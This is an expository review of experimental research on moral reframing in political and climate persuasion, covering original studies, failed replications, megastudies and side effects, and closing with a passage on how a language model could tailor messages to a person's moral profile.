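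Their review also covers other explanations. Familiar moral language may be easier to take in. In a 2013 experiment, conservatives were more willing to act on reframed environmental appeals partly because they found them clear and relatable. Readers can also use moral language to guess who is speaking. In a 2016 experiment, conservatives responded more favorably to reframed environmental appeals largely because they thought a conservative was behind them. If that is the main reason reframing works, the effect should shrink once readers learn that the author is on the other side, but it should persist if it comes from a real match of values.

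It's also possible that the reframed message has no effect and the conventional one reduces support. An argument for same-sex marriage based on equal rights might irritate conservatives so much that any other argument looks effective by comparison. Only a control group that reads something irrelevant can rule this out, and several of the early experiments didn't have one.

To test the match explanation, researchers usually ask people how well the article fits their values, then check whether the answers statistically account for the difference in opinion. This method, called mediation analysis, provides weak evidence here because someone who liked the article for any reason, such as its style or apparent author, may well report that it fits their values.

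### The environment and purity

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, ran five studies to find out why liberals and conservatives in the United States disagree so much about the environment. They suspected that environmentalists had been making their case in liberal terms.

In the first study, 187 people rated the morality of a man after reading about his day. In one version he recycled his water bottle after lunch, in another he threw it in the garbage, and a third didn't mention the bottle. On a scale from 1 to 6, liberals rated the man 4.54 on average if he recycled and 3.59 if he didn't. Conservatives' ratings did not differ significantly. In a survey of 476 students, liberals were also somewhat more likely to give moral reasons for protecting the environment, although the correlation was only 0.14.

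Next they looked at what environmental campaigners were telling people. Coders rated 51 persuasive YouTube videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on how much they drew on each foundation. Care had the highest average rating in both, at 3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the opinion pieces. Purity had the lowest, at 2.21 and 1.24.

In the experiment, 308 people recruited through Craigslist each read one of three articles. The care article described the destruction of nature and urged people to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. The purity article described contamination and urged people to clean it up, with pictures of smog over a city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking filthy water. The control group read about the history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity article expressed more concern for the environment, more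 support for environmental laws and more belief in climate change than those who read the care article. The purity article largely eliminated the gap between liberals and conservatives.

Feinberg and Willer's term "more conservative" is misleading because the sample leaned left, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), with a standard deviation of 1.32. The term refers to participants one standard deviation above the average, at about 4.4. That is barely to the right of the middle of the scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about committed conservatives.

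The purity article also had its own pictures, including a photograph of someone drinking dirty water, so the effect of the moral language can't be separated from the effect of the pictures. Conservatives reported more disgust after the purity article than after the care article, and Feinberg and Willer report in their later review that this disgust helped explain the change in attitudes. But a person drinking contaminated water is also a victim, so Kurt Gray's theory could explain the result equally well.

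### A broader test with mixed results

In 2014 another team of psychologists published a test that covered all five foundations and five issues: immigration, the environment, markets, social programs and education. Each participant saw ten short statements, such as the claim that economic freedom is a cornerstone of being American, and wrote two or three points supporting each. The control group gave their political opinions before this task instead of after it.

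One experiment, with 569 people in the analysis, presented conservative positions in different moral terms. Authority and purity statements made conservatives more conservative, by 0.39 and 0.26 standard deviations respectively, but loyalty statements had no effect. Presenting conservative positions in terms of care or fairness did not change liberals' views, although this is the case where reframing should have worked.

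The other experiment, with 558 people, used liberal positions. Care and fairness statements made liberals more liberal. Loyalty, authority and purity statements moved conservatives to the left by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as reframing predicts. But they also moved liberals to the left, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' responses, so this experiment gives campaigns no reason to show those statements only to conservatives.

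The clearest result was therefore that moral language strengthens views people already hold. Even this is uncertain, because people who have just written twenty or thirty points for one side may have persuaded themselves, regardless of the moral wording. Feinberg and Willer suspected that one-sentence statements contained too little to show what reframing can do.

### Four more issues, in both directions

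They gave their own answer in 2015 with six studies. In two, people wrote arguments themselves. The other four tested articles of roughly 260 to 350 words on health care, military spending, same-sex marriage and whether English should be the official language of the United States. The researchers presented official English, a conservative cause, to liberals as a way to help immigrants find better jobs and face less discrimination.

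People rated their support from 1 to 5. The table shows the differences on a scale from 0 to 100, which I calculated by dividing them by 4 and multiplying by 100. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Position | Audience | Reframed in terms of | Compared with | People in experiment | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
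| Obamacare | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness article | 258 | 9.5 | 1 to 18 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority article | 306 | 13 | 4.5 to 21.5 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness article | 261 | 14.5 | 4.5 to 24.5 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Article on skiing | 261 | 13 | 0.5 to 25.5 |
| Official English | Liberals | Fairness | Article on neckties | 278 | 10.5 | 2 to 19 |

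All the differences favor the reframed article, and they are large for a few minutes of reading on topics where people rarely change their minds. But the ranges are so wide that the true effects could be very small or very large. The health care article also had a smaller effect on support for universal health care in general than on support for Obamacare, and the 6.5-point difference for universal health care was not quite significant. As in the environmental experiment, "conservatives" and "liberals" here are people one standard deviation from the average of a left-leaning sample. In the health care experiment, the "conservatives" are at 4.7 on a 7-point scale.

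The same-sex marriage experiment is the most informative because it had both a conventional article and a control group. Conservatives who read that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than those in the control group, who read about skiing. The conventional article, about equal rights, didn't persuade conservatives, but it didn't make them less supportive than the control group either.

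In the health care and military experiments, people already likely to agree responded about equally well to both articles, so a campaign could have sent the reframed one to everybody. In the same-sex marriage experiment, however, liberals who read the loyalty article were 11 points less supportive than those who read the fairness article, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

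The health care experiment also gives an example of a "plausible link". The purity article made the case for helping sick people by presenting them as disgusting, arguing that leaving people uninsured means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans.

### Turning voters against their own candidate

Völkel and Feinberg (2016; journal version 2018) tested moral reframing on the 2016 US presidential election in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*. In late August, 397 people read a short attack on Donald Trump. The charge in the fairness version was that he discriminated against Muslims, and in the loyalty version that he dodged the draft during the Vietnam War and encouraged Russian spies. Conservatives who read the fairness version rated their likelihood of voting for him at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 56 for those who read the loyalty version.

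A few days later, 392 other people read one of two attacks on Hillary Clinton. One said she had failed Americans in Benghazi, where militants killed the US ambassador to Libya in 2012. The other appealed to fairness, saying she had taken millions from Wall Street banks for speeches. Liberals' likelihood of voting for her averaged 76 after the Benghazi attack and 63 after the fairness attack. The fairness attack also made liberals feel colder toward her, but no less willing to accept her as president.

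A 19-point gap would be remarkable in a real campaign, but the Trump result comes from just 85 conservatives, 45 in one group and 40 in the other. Its confidence interval runs from 6 to 32 points. In the Clinton experiment, Völkel and Feinberg could not show that the effect on voting differed between liberals and everyone else.

The two versions of each attack differed in their accusations as well as their moral language. Conservatives may simply think draft dodging is worse than discrimination. Some may even have favored Trump's proposed ban on Muslim visitors, which the fairness version mentioned, and liked him better for the reminder. Without a control group, we can't tell. Moderates were equally likely to vote for Trump after either version, even though their support had plenty of room to move. This is some evidence against the idea that the loyalty attack was simply stronger. The liberals'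 responses don't help settle the question because their likelihood of voting for him was already close to zero.

### A progressive who talks about family and country

The strongest early evidence on candidates comes from Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023), in *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*. They invented a Democratic candidate for the 2020 presidential election with a left-wing economic platform and varied how he justified it. In one version he talked about equality and social justice, in another about patriotism, family and respect for tradition, and in a third about growth and employment. The two experiments had 4,138 participants in total, and the later one used a nationally representative sample and a preregistered analysis plan.

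Conservatives' support was higher when the candidate used binding values than when he used individualizing ones, by 13 points on a 0 to 100 scale in one experiment and by 10 in the other, which used a representative sample. These estimates are for people who placed themselves two steps to the right of center, so they describe a more conservative group than the earlier studies did. Moderates' support was also higher with the binding version, by 5 and 4 points. Liberals' support was 4 and 3 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across all participants, the binding version gained 5 points in one experiment and 4 in the other, so this candidate could have used it with all voters.

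The first experiment included a control group that read no values-based justification. Conservatives in that group liked the candidate no better than those who read about social justice did. They also thought his values were just as far from their own, which suggests that they assume a progressive holds liberal values unless he gives a reason to think otherwise.

This helps explain why reframing works but doesn't settle the question. Readers knew that the candidate was a Democrat, so they can't have mistaken him for a Republican, but their view of him as a person seems to have changed. Conservatives who read the binding version felt that he shared more of their values, and people who felt this supported him more. Voelkel and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. An invented candidate also has no voting record, and no opponent to remind voters of it. Feinberg and Willer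 expect reframing to do little for a messenger whom the audience already despises, such as Trump making the fairness case for military spending to liberals.

The candidate's wording mattered at least as much as his policies. Moving from a moderately to a highly progressive platform gained him 4 points in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 1 point in the second. But when the researchers asked people to choose between him and Trump, they did not consistently find a larger framing effect among conservatives than among others.

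### Why should purity beat care?

Moral Foundations Theory may not predict these results. According to the theory, conservatives draw on all the foundations fairly evenly. If they care about harm as much as purity, an article about harm to the environment should match their values as well as one about contamination. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of online teaching notes on moral psychology, credits this objection to three people named Joan, Lars and Joseph. Questionnaire scores strengthen the objection, because even fairly conservative Americans tend to score higher on care than on purity.

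Feinberg and Willer anticipated the objection in 2015 and replied that the MFQ's designers built it to compare people with one another, not to compare one person's foundations. That defense is reasonable. But if the scores can't show whether a conservative cares more about purity than harm, they also can't show which foundation any individual ranks highest, which a campaign would need to know to personalize moral messages.

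They also argued that if conservatives really endorsed all five foundations equally, any moral argument should have persuaded them, but the conventional arguments didn't. This reasoning is circular because it uses the result to defend the theory that was supposed to explain it. A better argument is that conservatives say they value fairness but set it aside when it conflicts with loyalty, authority or purity, as their positions on taxes and same-sex marriage suggest.

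The best evidence for a match comes from the experiment on official English, where the researchers measured people's moral foundations directly and subtracted the average of each person's other four scores from their fairness score. Among people for whom fairness stood out, the fairness article raised support by 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale compared with the article on neckties. It had no significant effect on the others. This fits the match explanation well, but people with high fairness scores were already less supportive of official English, so their support had more room to rise. They were also more liberal, and when the researchers put ideology and fairness scores into the same analysis, they could no longer show that either one changed the article's effect.

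Another possibility is that conservatives have nothing against care, but have heard the care argument for environmental protection many times from people they disagree with. The purity argument would then work because it is less familiar, or because it doesn't sound like something the other side would say. Feinberg and Willer checked whether novelty mattered in the military experiment. It seemed to explain part of the effect until they accounted for whether readers had come to see the military as promoting fairness. That counts against the novelty explanation, but not against the idea that readers infer from moral language whose side an argument is on.

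### Why people rarely do it unaided

Few people try moral reframing, which is odd if it works. In the first of their 2015 studies, Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write a few sentences to convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered the most persuasive writers a chance to win $50. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74 percent appealed to care or fairness. About a third attacked conservatives' values, for instance by saying their religion should play no part in the law. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favor of official English, 8 percent appealed to liberal values and 70 percent to their own.

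People seem to have more trouble coming up with a reframed argument than recognizing one. When a new group of liberals saw the two articles on same-sex marriage, 64 percent picked the loyalty version as more likely to persuade conservatives. Among conservatives who saw the military articles, 85 percent picked the fairness version. The few reframed arguments that ordinary people had written didn't always work. Those by conservatives persuaded liberals better than conservatives' other arguments did, but those by liberals persuaded conservatives no better than liberals' other arguments.

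Conservatives may also be better at moral reframing in general. Völkel and Feinberg studied attacks on the 2016 candidates in YouTube videos and in arguments they had asked people to write. Clinton's opponents often appealed to care and fairness as well as loyalty, while Trump's opponents almost never mentioned authority or purity. Professional politicians show a similar pattern. Voelkel and colleagues counted moral words in 144 presidential debates since 2000 and found that appeals to binding values were least common among progressive candidates.

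People can learn to recognize a reframed argument. In *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) tested an online course called Perspectives, which teaches students about moral foundations and how to handle disagreement. Students took a six-question quiz, choosing the most effective moral argument for a liberal or conservative listener. Those who had taken the course got 61 percent right, compared with 49 percent for those still waiting to take it. In a separate group of 300 students, the average score rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 6 over a semester.

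The researchers based the quiz's correct answers on the course's own lesson about moral foundations, so the quiz measured whether students had learned the theory, not whether their choices would persuade anyone. Picking an argument from a list is also much easier than writing one. Two of the three researchers work for the institute that makes the course, and the final analysis included only 320 of the 775 students who enrolled in the main study.

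Language models can now write morally reframed messages, but people still have to be willing to use them. In the 2015 research, 20 percent of the liberals who recognized the reframed article as more persuasive said they would not send it, compared with 6 percent of the conservatives. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla offered 249 American liberals a choice between two environmental messages for a conservative audience. Seventy-three percent chose the one that appealed to conservative values, because they thought it would work. Those who refused said they wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Whichever message they had chosen, participants on the whole felt that the one in liberal terms had more integrity.

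Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, studied whether people would share messages for causes they already supported. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, describes five experiments, the largest with 1,468 people. Liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it talked about the sanctity of the family and social order than if it talked about autonomy and rights. They responded the same way to a message against separating immigrant families, and there was some evidence that they held back more on social media, where their friends could see the message, than on an anonymous platform. Conservatives were about equally willing to share messages against abortion or for stronger border control, whichever moral language the messages used.

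In the last experiment, with 389 people, liberals thought that sharing binding language would help spread conservative values, and those who thought so were less willing to share it. These were mostly hypothetical choices by online volunteers, who may behave differently with real posts. But a progressive campaign that depends on its supporters to share its messages could have trouble getting its reframed arguments to conservatives.

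## Replications, failures and side effects of moral reframing

Most of the experiments that made moral reframing well known had a few hundred participants. Later tests are larger, and in many of them the researchers preregistered their plans, recording what they would measure and how they would analyze it before collecting data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. The effects in these later tests are usually smaller and sometimes absent.

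### Ten climate messages in one experiment

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar et al., 2026) used one large experiment to compare the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on the same outcomes. The journal accepted the plan before the results were known, so it couldn't reject the paper for disappointing results. Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko, who had all published early successes with moral reframing, were on the team, so hostility to the idea can't explain the findings.

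The team first ran five replication studies on three of the strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. The megastudy had 13,544 American participants. Six of the ten messages each changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. None of them increased donations to environmental causes.

One message in the megastudy was a clear case of moral reframing, because it asked Americans to protect the purity of their land. ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study says this message had a large positive effect, although the most successful messages stressed the scientific consensus on climate change and warned readers about fake debates. The effect can't have been more than about 4 points. In Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment, by contrast, the purity article largely closed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

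The effects also differed little between Democrats and Republicans. This is a bigger problem for the theory than the size of the effects, because purity language should affect Republicans more if it works by matching conservative values.

A difference between parties is harder to detect than an overall effect, though. Suppose *n* people are split evenly between a message and a control group, and evenly between the two parties. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) are

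$$SE_{\text{overall effect}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad SE_{\text{party difference}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error of the party difference is twice that of the overall effect, so an experiment needs four times as many people to detect a party difference as an overall effect of the same size. If Voelkel and colleagues divided people evenly among ten messages and a control group, about 2,460 people took part in each comparison of a message with the control. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the party difference is about 2 points. A real party difference of 2 or 3 points on one message could have gone undetected, but one of 10 points, about the size the early studies suggested, would have been hard to miss.

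### A better result for purity

Another megastudy from the same month produced results much more favorable to moral reframing. For *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) invited behavioral scientists to submit ways of getting people to act on climate change, and tested 17 of them on 31,324 US residents. Feinberg, Willer and a colleague wrote the one based on binding foundations. Their text described America's landscapes as pristine and sacred, called damage to them a blemish on the nation's history, and asked participants to write about whether these places should be kept pure.

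The purity entry increased "financial advocacy" by 6 points compared with no message, more than any other entry. Financial advocacy combined a real donation decision with a promise to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels. On the donation alone, the purity entry added 7 percent of the maximum amount, with a confidence interval from 4 to 10. Another entry, which presented protecting the environment as patriotic, was the most effective at getting people to write to their representative, and the researchers delivered what they wrote. In the control group 41 percent wrote, and the reported odds ratio of 1.27 implies about 47 percent with the patriotic entry.

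The purity entry also increased Republicans' financial advocacy by 7 points, while most of the other entries had limited effects on them. But the increase among all participants was nearly as large, at 6 points, so purity again looks like a good message for the whole public. The strongest hint in favor of tailoring is that different entries did best in each party. Among Democrats, an entry about the power and emotional rewards of acting together did best on public and political advocacy. Even this may be partly luck, because the best of 17 entries within a subgroup tends to be one whose measured effect is inflated by chance.

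It's also unclear how much of the effect came from moral language. The study did not test a version of the same text framed in terms of care, and the writing task may have led people to persuade themselves. Some of the outcomes were promises that were easy to make. Even in the control group, 65 percent committed to attending a climate march. The donations were real, however, and they directly conflict with what Voelkel and colleagues found. Differences in the text, the writing task or the request for money could explain this, but nobody has tested which one does.

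### Replications that failed

Wolsko and colleagues (2016) reported one of the most cited successes in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. Their message for conservatives asked readers to take pride in the American tradition of civic duty and take responsibility for the land they call home. Compared with a message about reducing harm, it narrowed the political divide in conservation intentions, climate attitudes and donations. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the test in two preregistered studies in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. Appeals based on conservative values did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives in attitudes or intentions in either study.

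An earlier preregistered test had also failed. For *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) wrote three short environmental messages, each appealing to one binding foundation. The loyalty message asked people to protect nature "as a sign of loyalty to our country". A control group read a plain message with the same practical advice, such as recycling and driving less. In a pilot study, about two thirds of readers identified the foundation each message appealed to. The researchers then asked 705 Americans how likely they were to do ten things, such as composting, and whether they wanted more information about protecting the environment.

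None of the three messages narrowed the political gap on either question. Among people who read the plain message, intentions were 0.15 points lower on a 7-point scale for each step toward the conservative end of the 7-point political scale. To close the gap, a message would have had to add back about 0.15 points per step. The table shows how much each message added back.

| Message | Change in the gap per step | 95 percent confidence interval |
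|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Authority | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.05 |
| Purity | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |

So the purity message might have closed half the gap at most, well short of what Feinberg and Willer reported in 2013. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues used a few sentences where Feinberg and Willer used a full article with pictures. Kim and colleagues also compared their messages with a plain one, while Feinberg and Willer mainly compared theirs with a message about care, which may itself put conservatives off. Kim and colleagues couldn't afford to add a care condition to check this.

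They also mention that Crawford failed to replicate the key findings of one of Wolsko's experiments in an unpublished preregistered study from 2018, and that Çavdar replicated the purity result in Turkey in 2021.

### Using people's own moral values instead of their party

All of these experiments use people's politics as a proxy for their moral values. Failures might therefore come from misjudging those values, in which case measuring each person's values directly should help.

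Reinero and colleagues tested climate messages tailored to each person's top value in three experiments with 3,455 people. Two of the experiments were preregistered and used samples that matched the US census and were balanced between left and right. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. The tailored messages made people across the political spectrum modestly more concerned about climate change, more supportive of climate policy and more confident that action would help. Messages tailored to the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

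If most people put care first, though, personalizing mostly means sending people the care message. Suppose six in ten conservatives put care first. A campaign that sends every conservative the care message will match six in ten without collecting any data, while one that follows the stereotype and sends the purity message will mismatch at least six in ten. Personal data would help only with the remaining minority, so a modest average gain from personalizing could be very small when compared with a good generic message about care.

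The shared preference for care also makes it harder for moral matching to explain why a purity message did so well among Republicans in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy.

*Green and Good?* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment that measured people's moral foundations directly. The researchers showed 715 Americans either a control message or one of five climate messages, each about a single foundation. People whose foundations matched the message did not find it more effective or support climate policy more, but a mismatch did make people rate the message as less effective. With only 109 to 132 people per message, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as modest as the one Reinero and colleagues found. The sample was also 63 percent liberal.

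Both experiments suggest that a mismatched message may do more harm than a matched one does good. "Backfire" can mean that a mismatched message leaves people less supportive than if they had read nothing, which would be a serious risk for a campaign. More often in this research, the term means only that the message did worse than a neutral one. In *Green and Good?*, the mismatch lowered people's opinion of the message, which can happen without any change in their opinion of climate policy.

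*Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?*, an experiment with 3,868 people in Norway, shows that liking an argument can be very different from changing one's mind. It compared people with "universalist" values (care and equality) and people with "particularist" values (loyalty, authority and purity). Universalists tended to agree with every appeal for cutting emissions, whatever its moral language. Particularists tended to disagree with all the appeals except one about national interests and respect for local communities, which they liked a great deal. That appeal reduced the political divide in how much people agreed with it.

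But reading the appeals had no effect on people's broader climate attitudes. If the researchers had measured only agreement with each message, the experiment would have looked like a success. They still think moral language could matter over a longer period. They analyzed 1,039 Norwegian opinion articles spanning five years and found that writers increasingly relied on universalist arguments and seldom used the one that particularists liked. They suggest that this could slowly polarize the public, though a one-off experiment can't test that.

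### Masks, false news and abortion

Climate change may be an especially hard topic because Americans have heard so much about it. Results on other topics are mixed as well.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists ran two experiments comparing three kinds of argument for wearing face masks: moral arguments that matched people's ideology, moral arguments that didn't, and an argument with no moral appeal. Matched arguments worked better and mismatched ones generally worked worse, but only among relatively liberal people, who were already more willing to wear masks. Conservatives, the people a reframed message is supposed to reach, responded the same way to all the arguments.

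Stagnaro, Pink and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news*, used moral reframing to promote accuracy, a goal that hardly anyone would openly oppose. In a preregistered experiment, they gave 2,009 conservative Republicans either an essay called "Truth, an American Value" or an article on neckties. The essay argued that patriots put truth above their party, quoted the Bible and referred to the sanctity of truth. Participants then rated the accuracy of 20 actual news headlines, half true and half false.

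People who read the essay said they valued accuracy more, by 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The essay changed the difference between their ratings of true and false headlines by 0.01 on a 4-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.06, so any real improvement must have been tiny. The questions about valuing accuracy were very similar to the essay, and Stagnaro and colleagues point out that some participants may simply have given the answer it made look respectable. Even if the change was genuine, people may need to know what false news looks like before caring about accuracy can help them spot it.

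The most encouraging result comes from a preregistered field experiment with 1,034 voters, reported in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022). The 52 canvassers worked for a New England branch of Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. They listened for the values each voter expressed, rather than guessing them from the voter's party, and then made their case in those terms. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed attitudes to abortion policy.

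Kalla and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of long canvassing conversations, which found no effect on abortion attitudes. The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a randomized test of tailoring. The two studies may have differed in their canvassers, voters and scripts, and careful listening may persuade people for reasons unrelated to moral values. A voter who already supports abortion rights can also become more interested in acting without changing their mind. Isolating the effect of tailoring would require a comparison group in which equally attentive canvassers held similar conversations but made the same moral case to everyone.

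### Persuaded, but less willing to compromise

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, suspected that moral reframing could divide opposing sides further, although its supporters often recommend it as a way to bring them together. People who see their position as a matter of right and wrong are generally harder to persuade and less willing to compromise, so a moral argument that wins someone over might also make their new position more rigid.

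The researchers tested this in three experiments that asked American adults about new technologies they were unlikely to have firm views on. Some participants read that crime surveillance or hiring algorithms were harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty. Others read that the technology was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description. Participants then rated how much they supported the technology and how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs. The table shows the effects relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

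| Experiment | Participants | Argument against the technology | Increase in opposition | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance | 2,151 | Harm | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Crime surveillance | 2,151 | Liberty | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| Crime surveillance | 2,151 | Cost | 0.43 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Hiring algorithm | 1,590 | Harm and fairness | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| Hiring algorithm | 1,590 | Cost | 0.46 | −0.15 |
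| Hiring algorithm, repeated | 1,015 | Harm and fairness | 0.78 | +0.55 |
| Hiring algorithm, repeated | 1,015 | Cost | 0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally well. The moral arguments also made people see the issue as more of a moral one, while the practical arguments tended to make them see it as less of one. People who read moral arguments reported more anger and disgust, which may partly explain why they saw the issue in more moral terms.

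In the last experiment, the researchers also measured willingness to compromise, partly with a game for real money. They told participants that they would negotiate with someone who held the opposite view on the hiring algorithm. Each player picked one of six policies, ranging from using the algorithm fully to not using it at all, and they reached a deal only if both picked the same one. The policies split the payoff differently, so the share that a player's choice gave the opponent showed how much the player would concede. People who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group, while those who had read about cost did not differ significantly from it.

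People who read the moral argument were also more supportive of a mayoral candidate who shared their view and refused to negotiate. Their support for one who would negotiate was not significantly lower than that of people who had read about cost. The effects on compromise are small and not entirely consistent, and the researchers measured them right after a single message. The arguments weren't matched to individuals, so the experiments show the general effects of moral arguments, and a carefully reframed one might have different effects.

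*Green and Good?* found no evidence that matched moral messages make people angrier at those who don't care about the environment or less willing to have them as neighbors or friends, though its researchers had expected both effects. Climate change may already be such a moral issue for many Americans that one more message makes no difference. In the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact especially when combined with social norms*, Sylvia Xu, who led a 2026 meta-analysis of moral appeals, suggests that they may inflame conflict on polarized topics such as climate policy and act more like a reminder of social norms on calmer ones such as paying taxes. She plans to study this next.

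Whether entrenchment is a drawback depends on what the persuader wants. A mediator needs both sides to be able to settle, but a campaign may welcome supporters who won't change their minds, and moral conviction also makes people more likely to take part in politics. The risk of entrenchment therefore gives a campaign little reason to avoid moral language if it wants votes and doesn't care about the state of public debate.

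### Why the early effects were larger

Chance and selective publication could explain much of the decline. Suppose a reframed article really adds 3 points of support, and researchers test it on two groups of 150 people, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the difference is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{150}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

The result will be statistically significant in the expected direction only if the measured difference is above about 5.7 points, almost twice the true effect. About 18 percent of such experiments will exceed that threshold by chance, and their average result will be about 7 points. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see what looks like a reliable 7-point effect when the true effect is 3 points, even if no researcher has done anything wrong.

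Research in a neighboring field provides direct evidence of this problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments on whether people judge the same moral choice differently when it is described in positive or negative terms. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The correction for moral reframing could be larger or smaller. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomized experiments on moral appeals, concludes that appeals work better when they fit the audience's values, but that non-moral appeals often work as well or better. Any bias in those experiments would also affect the review's conclusions.

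Most experiments also use one message for each moral foundation, and one article may simply be better than another. Suppose the persuasiveness of individual articles varies with a standard deviation of 3 points for reasons unrelated to moral foundations, such as a good opening or a memorable photograph. Two articles will then typically differ by about 3√2, or 4.2 points, even if the foundations make no difference. Adding participants only gives a more precise estimate of the difference between those two articles, so the megastudies have the same weakness when they test one text per strategy. Researchers would need to write many purity and care articles and compare the averages.

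Climate politics has also changed, and Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, describe many older climate messaging studies as outdated for that reason. A conservative in 2013 may have been more open to a new argument about pollution than one today who has heard a decade of fighting over climate policy. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the purity message did well among Republicans in 2026.

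### What the proponents say and what holds up

Proponents can reply that the failed tests used weak messages. Feinberg and Willer had already said that reframing fails when the link between the value and the policy is unconvincing, and Kim and colleagues accept that their own wording may have been too weak or may have needed more than one binding foundation. The reply is fair when the message was a few sentences on recycling, but it could explain away any failure if nobody can tell a strong message from a weak one before seeing the results. Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy is a better answer, because Feinberg, Willer and their colleague chose their text in advance and it was among the best of 17.

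The megastudy team's reply is more modest. Jan Voelkel compares a short message to a session of physical therapy, which shows what needs to change but doesn't fix the problem by itself. His colleagues say that other messages could still work, and they plan to test the best ones in the field. Willer told Reinhart and Pobis that he is open to finding that psychological techniques don't help change public opinion on climate change at all.

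Ads that rely on the choice of speaker rather than on moral foundations have had some success in the field. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that Goldberg and colleagues ran a month of online video ads for conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom conservatives were likely to identify with. Republicans' acceptance of global warming and its human causes rose by several percentage points between surveys taken before and after the ads. This result fits the suspicion that reframed arguments work partly by making the speaker sound like one of the audience's own.

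The evidence still supports the claim that arguments based on loyalty or purity can persuade people, including conservatives. The best support comes from the purity message and the earlier experiments on an invented progressive candidate. On climate change, it is more realistic to expect an effect of a few points. Much less evidence supports the claim that a campaign should choose its moral language according to each voter's party.

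## How a language model tailors a message to moral values

Few people reframe a moral argument unaided, so a model that could do it for them would remove an obstacle. Tailoring a message to one person's values takes four steps: obtaining a moral profile of the person, choosing a frame (a foundation and a plausible link from it to the policy), writing the message, and adapting it when the person replies. A city that wants Ruth, the retired nurse, to recycle would need to learn her scores, decide whether to appeal to care or purity, write a few sentences about rivers, and answer her when she objects that the sorting rules are confusing.

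Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and on models less capable than current ones. Their results still help show where the process can fail. A mistake in one step carries over into the next, so if the profile is wrong, even a well-written message will appeal to the wrong value.

### Obtaining a moral profile

A completed MFQ gives a person's MFQ scores by definition, but those scores are noisy. Six different but equally good questions about purity would have given Ruth a somewhat different total. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and α is the scale's reliability, the typical size of this error is

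$$s\sqrt{1 - \alpha}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 6 points out of 30. With an alpha of 0.74, the average Haidt reported for the full scales, the typical error in a score is about 3 points. Ruth scored 24 for care and 21 for purity, so even after 30 questions a persuader can't be sure which of the two she really ranks higher.

A political label is easier to get but much less informative. If ideology correlates with a foundation at *r*, a guess based on ideology will typically miss the person's score by

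$$s\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

A persuader who knows nothing about Ruth and guesses the average will typically be off by 6 points. With the correlations that Castilla-Estévez found outside the United States, knowing her ideology reduces the error to about 5.5 points for authority and 5.9 for care. With the higher correlations in Haidt's mostly American database, the errors are still 5.0 and 5.7. Knowing only her party should reduce the error slightly less, because party doesn't separate moderates from people with strong views.

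People's own writing might reveal more, but by the same formula, guesses based on it would need a correlation as high as 0.87 with their scores to halve the error.

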